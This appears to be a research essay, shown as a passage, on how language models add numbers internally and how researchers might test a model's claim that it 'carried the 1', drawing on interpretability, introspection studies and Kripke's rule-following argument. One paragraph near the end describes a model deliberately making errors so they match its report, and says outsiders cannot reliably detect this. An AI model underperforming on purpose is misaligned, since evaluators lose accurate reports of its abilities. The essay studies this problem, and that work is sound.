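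The researchers could also change the answer by moving the state along the circles, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work by the research company Goodfire, says in a footnote that this leaves the story "compelling, but incomplete". The circles seem to be a stable feature of the model, since *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training sharpened them at the same layer.

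Tanja Baeumel, who also proposed one-digit lookahead, and other colleagues have argued that models have separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. In *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), they looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, and swapped only those neurons' activity between two sums. For example, 347+231 is 578 and 261+512 is 773. If the units neurons' activity from the second sum replaces their activity in the first, the answer to the first should become 573.

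In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, the swap produced exactly the intended answer in 15 to 68.5 percent of additions, depending on the model and digit. The separation between digits is not complete. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer in which the tens digit changed too. None of these sums had a carry.

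### Where the accounts conflict

The studies differ on how much of the network takes part in addition. In Llama 3 8B, the digit circuits included an average of 60 percent of the neurons in each layer examined, compared with 1.5 percent in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Much of this difference probably comes from the threshold each team set for counting a neuron as involved.

The small rules and the circles may also overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule in one account and belongs to the group with period 10 in the other. It is still unclear whether the rules form a procedure that works for any two numbers or a loose collection with gaps. Llama 3.1 8B reuses a small set of neurons for four tasks, which suggests a procedure, at least for this model and small numbers.

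The digit-circuit and circle accounts conflict when an addition involves a carry. Without a carry, both allow a researcher to change the tens digit and leave the units alone, because adding 10 to a number moves it on the circles with periods 20, 50 and 100 but not on those with periods 2, 5 and 10. With a carry, rotation gives the right tens digit automatically, whereas a separate tens circuit needs information from the units. Suppose a researcher starts with 36+51=87 and swaps in the units activity from 36+59. If the swap affects only the units digit, the answer will be 85 instead of 95. According to Dalton, Baeumel's team found that patching its circuits failed to adjust carries properly. This suggests that the circuits are only part of how the models add.

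The table lists the errors we would expect under each account, including Wen and colleagues' account of a noisy carry estimate. We deduced these errors from the accounts rather than observing them in experiments.

| Account | Likely wrong answers to 36+59 | Hardest sums |
|---|---|---|
| Many small rules | No single pattern | Particular pairs, perhaps in only one order |
| Rotation on circles | 85 or 105 if the large circles are imprecise, 94 or 96 if the odd-or-even signal is weak | No special difficulty with carries |
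| Shared addition module | The same as for rotation | The same pairs of numbers in sums and in questions about hours |
| Separate digit circuits | 85, if the carry does not reach the tens | Sums with carries |
| Noisy estimate of the carry | Few errors, because the units total of 15 is far from 10 and 20 | Sums close to needing one more or one fewer carry |

Yan and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B consistently got some sums right with the numbers in one order and wrong with them in the other. The first row would help explain this, because a rule that responds to the first number may have no counterpart for the second.

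### Errors near the point of carrying

Wen and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a network's activations, on the last layer at a middle digit of the answer. The probes identified the digit the model was about to write with 98.8 percent accuracy, the last digit of the column's sum with 98.6 percent, the incoming carry with 96.8 percent and the correct digit with 94.9 percent. So the activations often contain the correct digit even when the model writes a wrong one.

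The researchers then used the probes to correct the model's digits. Using the probes for both the column sum and the carry, they got 86.7 percent of digits right. Replacing the probe's carry with the true carry raised this to 96.0 percent, while replacing the column sum instead raised it to 90.5 percent. Carries therefore seem to be the weaker part of the computation.

Their causal test is less convincing. For one group of columns, they pushed the last layer's state from a typical case of writing 4 with a carry of 1 towards a typical case of writing 5 with a carry of 2. Borderline cases changed after a smaller push than typical ones. But a push from "4" towards "5" at the last layer should make the model write 5, with borderline cases changing first, whether or not the direction represents a carry. The best evidence for the account is still that errors peak near the point of carrying, which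 a researcher can plot from the sums and answers alone.

### A carry that researchers can read but not change

Dalton tried to change a carry directly in two released versions of Olmo-3-7B, an early one trained to imitate example answers and the final one, also trained with reinforcement learning. At the end of the prompt, probes identified the carry into a column with 71 percent accuracy in the early version and 74 percent in the final one, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common value. This is weak evidence that the model computes carries, because a probe that detected only whether the digits in the next column are large would also beat guessing.

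Dalton then tried three ways of reversing a carry. An intervention succeeded only if it changed one digit of the answer as the new carry required and left the other digits unchanged.

1. Pushing the activity along the direction that the probe had found did no better than pushing it in random directions.
2. An alignment search learned which part of the activity to swap between two sums with opposite carries. On 64 new pairs, it gave the predicted answer in 1.6 percent of cases for the imitation version and 12.5 percent for the final one, or one pair and eight pairs. The part that it learned to swap took up about half of the dimensions available.
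3. Replacing all the activity at the eight tokens before the column's calculation, at layer 27, never gave the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

Feucht and colleagues used a related method on whole sums in Llama 3.1 8B, and just after layer 18 it succeeded almost every time. Models may represent carries too, despite the failures of Dalton's interventions. The second and third interventions took place while the model was writing out its working, with sums of four digits. The earlier text was still there, so the model may have recovered the original carry from it. Dalton adds that the carry may be spread over many tokens and layers, or that the interventions may have been in the wrong place. The failures therefore don't refute a model's report that it carried.

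### Whether written working drives the answer

Only the final version of Olmo-3-7B gained reliably from written working. The imitation version's gain of 5.0 percentage points and an intermediate version's loss of 2.6 points could both be due to chance. When Dalton compared the imitation and final versions on the same 290 problems, the final version's gain was 3.8 points larger, with a 95 percent interval from −2.1 to 9.7, so it isn't clear that the later training made working more useful. The comparison also leaves out unfinished replies, which removed about half of the final version's six-digit problems.

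A gain in accuracy doesn't show that the content of the working matters, so Dalton tested this more directly by giving each version the other's working. On ten problems, both versions could answer correctly without any working, but the imitation version had written working that led to a wrong answer. Given this working, the imitation version repeated the wrong answer all ten times, while the final version repeated it seven times and gave the right answer three times. The faulty working therefore usually overrode an answer that the models could otherwise produce. However, it stopped just before the final answer, so they may only have copied an almost complete result.

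Dalton also interrupted the working at various points and asked for an immediate answer. The models were often right before the working began, did much worse in the middle and recovered near the end. Halfway through, at most 19 percent of runs had reached a right answer that stayed right at every later interruption. If the models had settled on an answer and then written working to go with it, we would expect them to do better in the middle. But the drop may also occur because an interrupted model gives a partial result from the last line, even if the information for the full answer is still in its activations.

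Statements about carries matter in a similar way. Blocking the model's attention to a single line that used a carry disrupted the answer no more than blocking a random line, perhaps because the line before it usually mentions the carry too. Blocking both lines disrupted it more. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Version | Nothing blocked | Random pair of lines blocked | Both carry lines blocked |
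|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 92.9 | 89.3 | 57.1 |
| Intermediate | 78.6 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| Final | 92.9 | 78.6 | 53.6 |

These percentages are all out of 28 problems, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Blocking the carry lines also changed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the loss of the carry can't explain the whole effect.

Most of a line's influence is on nearby lines. In the final version, blocking a line changed the predictions for the next line about 65 times as much as those for lines eleven or more places later. This fits a model that works from one line to the next, as its written working suggests. Other models may not do this, such as Qwen3-32B, whose carries were mostly false.

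### Asking a model whether its computation changed

After a direct answer, a model has no written working to read, so a report based on how it added would have to draw on its activations. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can report anything about their activations. Ferrara altered part of a model's activity, for instance by scaling or replacing it, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. In sham trials, Ferrara asked the same question but altered nothing. The study covered eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, on twelve sets of questions, including arithmetic.

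None of the eight could reliably tell real trials from shams. The largest test used 11,216 pairs of trials from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Given one real trial and one sham, their reports would pick out the real one 50.07 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Qwen always reported no change, while Mistral nearly always reported one, in 95 percent of real trials and 90 percent of shams in a smaller test.

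The information was nevertheless in the activations. A probe at the altered layer distinguished real trials from shams with 95.8 percent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 percent in Mistral. At later layers, probes made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report such changes, which was correct in all 100 real trials and all 100 shams. So the task is possible, but the ordinary models had not learned to do it.

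Qwen always answered no, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 in real trials and 0.86 in shams. An outsider would therefore have learned more by asking for a confidence rating than by asking only for a yes or no.

Ferrara notes that changes imposed from outside give only indirect evidence about ordinary computation. Most of the tests altered one place in the network and asked about it immediately, and the results may not hold for larger or commercial models. Ferrara's results differ from Lindsey's, in which the best Claude models sometimes noticed and named a planted concept. One reason may be model size. Another may be that a planted concept gives the model something to name, while scaled or deleted activity usually doesn't. Ferrara's results make it less likely that a small open model's account of carrying digits is based on its activations, but they don't rule it out.

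### What errors, length and effort could have revealed

A model's errors could have shown that its short sums don't depend on a separate carrying step. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 sums right and about 1,950 wrong. If most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, in either direction and on sums with and without carries, that would be evidence against the school method.

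An outsider would probably explain that pattern as a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit, the same account that fitted 36+59. Errors alone would not suggest circles, because the large circles supply the estimate and the small ones supply the last digit. The two accounts describe much the same method at different levels of detail, and the less detailed one is enough to judge the report "I carried the 1".

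Llama 3.1 8B often fails on questions like "What is twenty months after October?", usually because it adds the numbers correctly but doesn't turn the sum into a month. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal state from questions that the model had got wrong into an addition prompt, it produced the correct sum, such as 30, in 63 percent of cases. An outsider who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model can't add 20 and 10 in this setting.

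An outsider might still find signs of the hidden sum. If the model worked out six months after August by adding 8 and 6, and got 4 instead of 14, it would answer April instead of February. A slip in counting through the months would more likely give January or March.

Dalton's study includes two results that needed no access to activations. In one, the models had to write the answer starting with the units, and accuracy fell from 86 to 57 percent for the final version and from 82 to 23 percent for the imitation version. This order should be easier for a model that adds from right to left, so the drop is evidence against the usual report. The evidence is only moderate because the two conditions used different sums and the reversed format is unfamiliar.

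The other concerned carries. The models were most accurate (97 to 100 percent) on sums where a carry ran through every column, and least accurate (66 to 74 percent) on sums whose digits suggest carries but form no long chain. Plain column addition would not produce this pattern. However, some long-chain sums may be easy because they are familiar. One of them, 9999+1, appeared in the model's published training data.

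Length was less useful, because nearly any procedure would predict the fall in accuracy that Dalton found with longer numbers.

Measuring effort would have revealed even less about direct answers. If Llama 3.1 8B does most of a sum at one layer, a carry adds no tokens and probably few layers. A researcher measuring the layer at which the answer settles might find no difference between 32+47, which has no carry, and 36+59, which has one. That result would be evidence against the model passing a carry from layer to layer, but it would not show whether the model used rotation or recall.

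An outside researcher could test written working more thoroughly by changing one written carry, replaying the otherwise unchanged working, and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. This requires only a way to put text before the answer, which some providers allow. It would avoid a weakness of Dalton's internal interventions, which left the earlier text unchanged.

Outside tests could not have found Ferrara's main result. They could show that Qwen always gives the same answer, but not whether the information was missing from the network or present and unreported.

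The internal studies also can't yet confirm most of the outside results, because the two kinds of research used different sums. The four accounts of direct addition are based on numbers of at most three digits, while the clearest patterns of close-carry errors come from numbers with dozens of digits and from commercial models that outsiders can't inspect. Wen and colleagues come closest to joining the two. They measured both errors and activations in one model on the same long sums, but did not ask the model how it had added.

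## What can be established from outside

Suppose a model explains every sum by saying that it added the columns from right to left and carried where necessary. Someone who sees only its answers might want to establish any of four claims:

1. The report is false.
2. The report fits the model's behaviour.
3. The report is true.
4. The report is true because the model has access to its own process.

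To show that the report is false, a researcher needs a prediction that clearly fails. As explained earlier, errors on sums like 146+251=397 but not on sums like 148+249=397 count against plain column addition. The tens column totals 9 in both sums, so these errors also count against a looser version of the report, in which the model carries but is unreliable when a column totals 9.

To show that a model's account of its arithmetic fits its behaviour, a researcher has to find errors where the reported procedure would produce them and show that the known alternatives explain those errors less well. With enough wrong answers, a researcher can do this without access to the model's internals.

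It is harder to show that the model's report is true, because different processes can produce the same errors. The researcher has to rule out procedures that nobody has thought of yet, or look inside the network.

The fourth claim also requires that the report depend on the process. Lindsey calls a description grounded if it would have changed had the internal state been different, and also requires that this influence not pass through the model's own output. A model that reads its answer of 303 to 152+251 and concludes that it must have dropped a carry is making an inference any reader could make. Its report may be true, but it does not satisfy the fourth claim, and counting right and wrong sums cannot distinguish it from a report that does.

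### How much a successful prediction is worth

Suppose a researcher thinks the reported procedure and one rival are equally likely. The reported procedure would produce a certain pattern of errors 90 percent of the time, and the rival would produce it 60 percent of the time. If the pattern appears, the probability that the report is true becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

So the successful prediction has raised the researcher's confidence only from 50 to 60 percent. If the rival would produce the pattern just 10 percent of the time, confidence would rise to 90 percent. Passing a test is weak evidence if the rival would probably have passed it too.

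Both figures assume that one of the two procedures is right. The table shows what happens if a third procedure, which the researcher did not list, also produces the pattern 90 percent of the time.

| Starting probabilities (reported, listed rival, unlisted rival) | Listed rival produces the pattern 60% of the time | Listed rival produces it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, none | 60% | 90% |
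| 40%, 40%, 20% | 46% | 62% |
| A third each | 38% | 47% |

More evidence of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. With only two candidates, a second independent result as good as the one in the last column would raise 90 percent to 99. With the unlisted rival at 20 percent, it would raise 62 percent to 66, and no number of such results could raise it above 67, because the unlisted rival explains them all equally well. Testing more sums of the same type helps even less, since it only measures the same pattern more precisely.

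In research on children's addition, solution times fitted the min strategy for years, but a mixture of strategies, which researchers had not listed as a rival explanation, could also account for them.

Conclusions from failed predictions are more robust. If the pattern does not appear in the 90-against-10 case, confidence in the report falls to 10 percent. Adding the unlisted rival at 20 percent lowers it only to 9.5 percent. An outsider can therefore reject a specific report much more confidently than they can confirm one.

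### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke (1982) gave the best-known argument that a finite record of behaviour fits more than one rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with a sum. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. They work out 68+57 and answer 125. A sceptic replies that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

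- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the person's earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic is asking what fact about the person makes it the case that they meant one function and not the other, rather than how we know which one they meant. Kripke argues that none of the proposed facts settles this.

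Only the more modest point from Kripke's example matters for testing a self-report, which is that any finite set of sums fits many rules. A model's answers leave even more possibilities open than his example does, because many procedures can compute the same function. Someone who doubts a model's report usually doubts that it used the procedure it described, not that it means addition by "plus".

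Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models. In their experiments, models were nearly always right on additions up to the longest numbers in their training, then failed abruptly on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range but did not remove the sudden drop in accuracy. Barman and colleagues say a model that had learned something like quus would behave this way. The abrupt failures are good evidence that these models did not learn a procedure that works at every length. The models may still have been carrying at the lengths where they succeeded, because a network that carries could also fail abruptly when it runs out of layers.

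One reply to the sceptic is that plus is simpler than quus. David Lewis wrote that "quadding is worse by a disjunction", meaning that someone who quadds has to do one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Critics object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from the simplest theory of their past behaviour. This objection has little force here, because an outsider studying a network does have to infer its procedure, as in any other science.

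Simplicity is an unreliable guide to a network's method, because a procedure that seems strange to a person may be easy for a network to learn. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) trained small networks on sums that wrap around, as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 8+6 is 2. Some networks used the "clock" method, the addition of angles that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Others used the "pizza" method, which takes the point midway between the two numbers' positions on the circle and doubles its angle. The method a network learned depended on details such as its width, and it's hard to see how an outsider could have predicted it from simplicity.

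The two methods can give identical answers and still differ in confidence. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the score that each assigns to a possible answer c when adding a and b. Leaving out constants, and writing k for the angle that represents one unit:

- Clock: cos(k(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour circle, 8+6 and 10+4 both give 2. The extra factor is 0.87 for 8+6 and 0 for 10+4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. For 10+4, the network has to rely on circles of other sizes. An outsider who can read token probabilities could look for this effect by comparing sums with the same total but different gaps between a and b.

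Even this might not settle whether the two networks add in "different" ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. A self-report is therefore true or false only at some level of detail, which the researcher has to choose before the test. For a network that uses circles, "I worked out the last digit separately" may be true and "I carried a 1 into the tens" false.

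Knowing how models are built also rules out some accounts of how they do arithmetic. A network with fewer than a hundred layers can't pass a carry through a hundred columns in a single pass if it handles one column per layer, and no network could have stored the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Kripke's objection to appealing to how a machine is built doesn't apply here, because he was looking for a fact that determines which answer is correct, while a researcher testing a self-report only wants to know what the network does.

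Interventions can separate explanations that fit all the existing observations. In Lindsey's experiments, some trials planted a concept in the model's activity and the others did nothing unusual. A model that detected only that something was odd would do as well as one that detected the planted concept. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was planted in its activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these concepts as planted thoughts too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, both models still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart. Sums like 146+251 similarly separate two explanations of a model's arithmetic that agree about most other sums.

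### Reports that are right by luck

A model that describes the textbook method after every sum may be right only by coincidence. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, compare this to someone who has read that people judge how common things are by how easily examples come to mind. That person may correctly say they are doing this without having noticed it.

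The best remedy is to study a process that the model could not have read about. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this by extending Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with random weights. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, for example which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer, given features such as noise and price. They never stated the weights in training. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much weight it had given each feature.

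Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. So the reports became accurate long after the choices did, with no training in how to report. In smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, although the choices were good. A model's skill at a task is evidently a poor guide to whether it can describe how it does the task.

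Training a model on an odd carrying rule, as proposed earlier, would apply the same design to addition. If the model described the rule correctly, it couldn't have copied the description from a textbook, but this wouldn't establish the fourth claim. Morris and Plunkett point out that training may produce the new behaviour and the new description separately, so that the description is accurate without depending on the process it describes. They call this causal bypassing.

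Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause of models' choices and reports by measuring which parts of the added training mattered for each. The overlap between these parts averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. The scores did not separate the two groups well enough to judge a single model, and the researchers note that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator". This is probably the best available evidence for the fourth claim, and it required access to the network.

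### Explanations that come after the answer

A researcher can plant a wrong answer to test whether a model's later explanation depends on anything besides the problem and the answer given. Where the provider allows it, the researcher writes 85 into the model's reply to 36+59, then asks how it got that. If the model describes steps leading to 85 without noting the error, its explanation follows the text. Planting 95 would be less useful because the network predicts the answer itself while reading the question, so an explanation leading to 95 could follow either the prediction or the text.

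If the model objects to the 85, this is only weak evidence that it has access to its earlier activity, since it may have just checked the sum. Lindsey's version of the experiment gives stronger evidence because it also changes the model's internal activity. When Lindsey planted the out-of-place word "bread" in Claude Opus 4.1's reply, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. So some models use their earlier activity when they judge a past answer. An outsider can plant the word but can't insert the pattern.

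Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. When Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models to rate emotional states, such as interest, the question shifted the internal measure of the state by about three standard deviations. Where ratings and states were clearly related, the state measured after the question explained 13.6 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.0 percent for the state measured before it.

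This kind of reactivity can't alter a sum that the model has already answered, and starting a new conversation for each sum protects the later ones. It can still affect the report itself, and asking in several ways to see which details stay the same is only a partial remedy.

### When a request changes the method

Asking a model for its steps is more disruptive. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), writing out the steps changes the computation inside the network, which begins to fetch intermediate results from the text and update them.

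Telling a model not to show its working doesn't reliably stop it from doing so. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave 29 open models school mathematics problems and told them not to show any working under any circumstances. The models still wrote more than 16 tokens a third of the time. Across three sets of questions, between 44 and 68 percent of these longer answers contained a reasoning step, compared with at most 1 percent of the shorter ones.

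Models wrote long answers more often on harder mathematics questions. If they do the same with sums, they will use written working on the sums they would otherwise get wrong. The difference in accuracy between easy and hard types will then shrink, which could hide the pattern a researcher is looking for.

Ariel and colleagues forced the model to answer directly by writing the opening of its answer and stopping it after 16 more tokens. Across six wordings of the request, the accuracy of the forced answers on the school problems stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 percent, while the accuracy of the unforced answers varied with the amount of working. For addition, the token limit should be just long enough for the sum. The method isn't perfect, because one model's answers changed unusually when the researchers began its reply.

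The flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. If the provider also doesn't allow a forced answer, the researcher can test only whether the model's report fits the content or amount of its written working. Showing the model five solved examples might substitute, since this cut the share of long answers on the school problems from 43.7 to 4.0 percent, but the examples may also affect how the model adds.

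### Changing methods, rare errors and deliberate errors

A model may change methods with the length of the numbers, so the researcher should draw a separate conclusion for each length, such as "The report is false for six-digit sums."

Near-perfect accuracy causes a different problem, because rare errors may not appear in the test. If a model gets all of n independent sums right, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). After 3,000 correct answers, it could be making one error in a thousand, and those errors could all be of one type. The remedies are the harder sums and token probabilities described earlier.

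A model may also make mistakes on purpose, perhaps because the prompt suggests that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, or because it is playing the part of a pupil. A forgotten carry is a believable mistake, so deliberate errors may well take that form and match the model's report without being evidence for it. To check for this, the researcher can present the same sums in several settings, such as a test, an invoice and a request that stresses accuracy. Errors that come from a limit of the network should appear in all of them. However, a model that makes the same deliberate errors in every setting would pass this check, and an outsider has no reliable way to detect it.

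### What is easier than with people

In some ways models are much better subjects than people. A person asked to add 147+256 a thousand times would soon remember the answer. A model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one (provided any memory feature is off), so a researcher can repeat the same sum under the same conditions and measure how often each wrong answer appears. The researcher can also change one digit and keep everything else the same.

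Reactivity is also easier to measure, because the researcher doesn't need a separate group that works in silence. The researcher can save a conversation just after an answer, make several copies, and ask a differently worded question in each. The answer and everything before it are identical, so any differences between the accounts come from the wording or from chance. Chance differences average out over repeated runs.

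These advantages last only while the model stays the same. A provider may update or retire it, so the researcher should use a dated version and save every reply.

### A protocol

The following test requires only a program that sends sums to a model and stores the replies, though some steps depend on what the provider allows. Before looking at any errors, the researcher should write down which errors to expect from the procedure the model reports and from each rival procedure. They should also keep half the sums for a final check, so that they can't choose a rival to fit errors they have already seen.

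1. Collect direct answers. Use a new conversation for each sum, don't mention method, and force a short answer if possible. Include matched types such as 147+256, 152+251, 146+251 and 148+249, at several lengths. If the model makes as many errors on the sums without a carry as on those with two, this counts against a report of carrying.

2. Ask for the report. Continue copies of each conversation with different questions, including which column the model started with and where a mistake was most likely. If its accounts of the same answer contradict each other, at least one of them is false.

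3. Plant wrong answers and ask the same questions. If the model explains an answer it never gave as readily as its own, this counts against the claim that it has access to its process. The report could still be true.

4. Compare the errors with the written predictions, one length at a time. If a rival predicts the difficult sums better than the reported procedure does, and does so again on the sums kept back, the report is probably false at that length.

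5. Impose the reported procedure and a rival, as described earlier. If the errors in free performance resemble those under the rival more closely, this counts against the report.

6. If the model writes out its working, change one carry and let it continue from there. If it reaches the original answer without correcting the carry, that written carry probably did not determine the answer.

7. Use a textbook's account and another model's account to predict the same errors. If either does as well as the model's own report, the test has found no sign that the model has access to its process, even if the report passed every other step.
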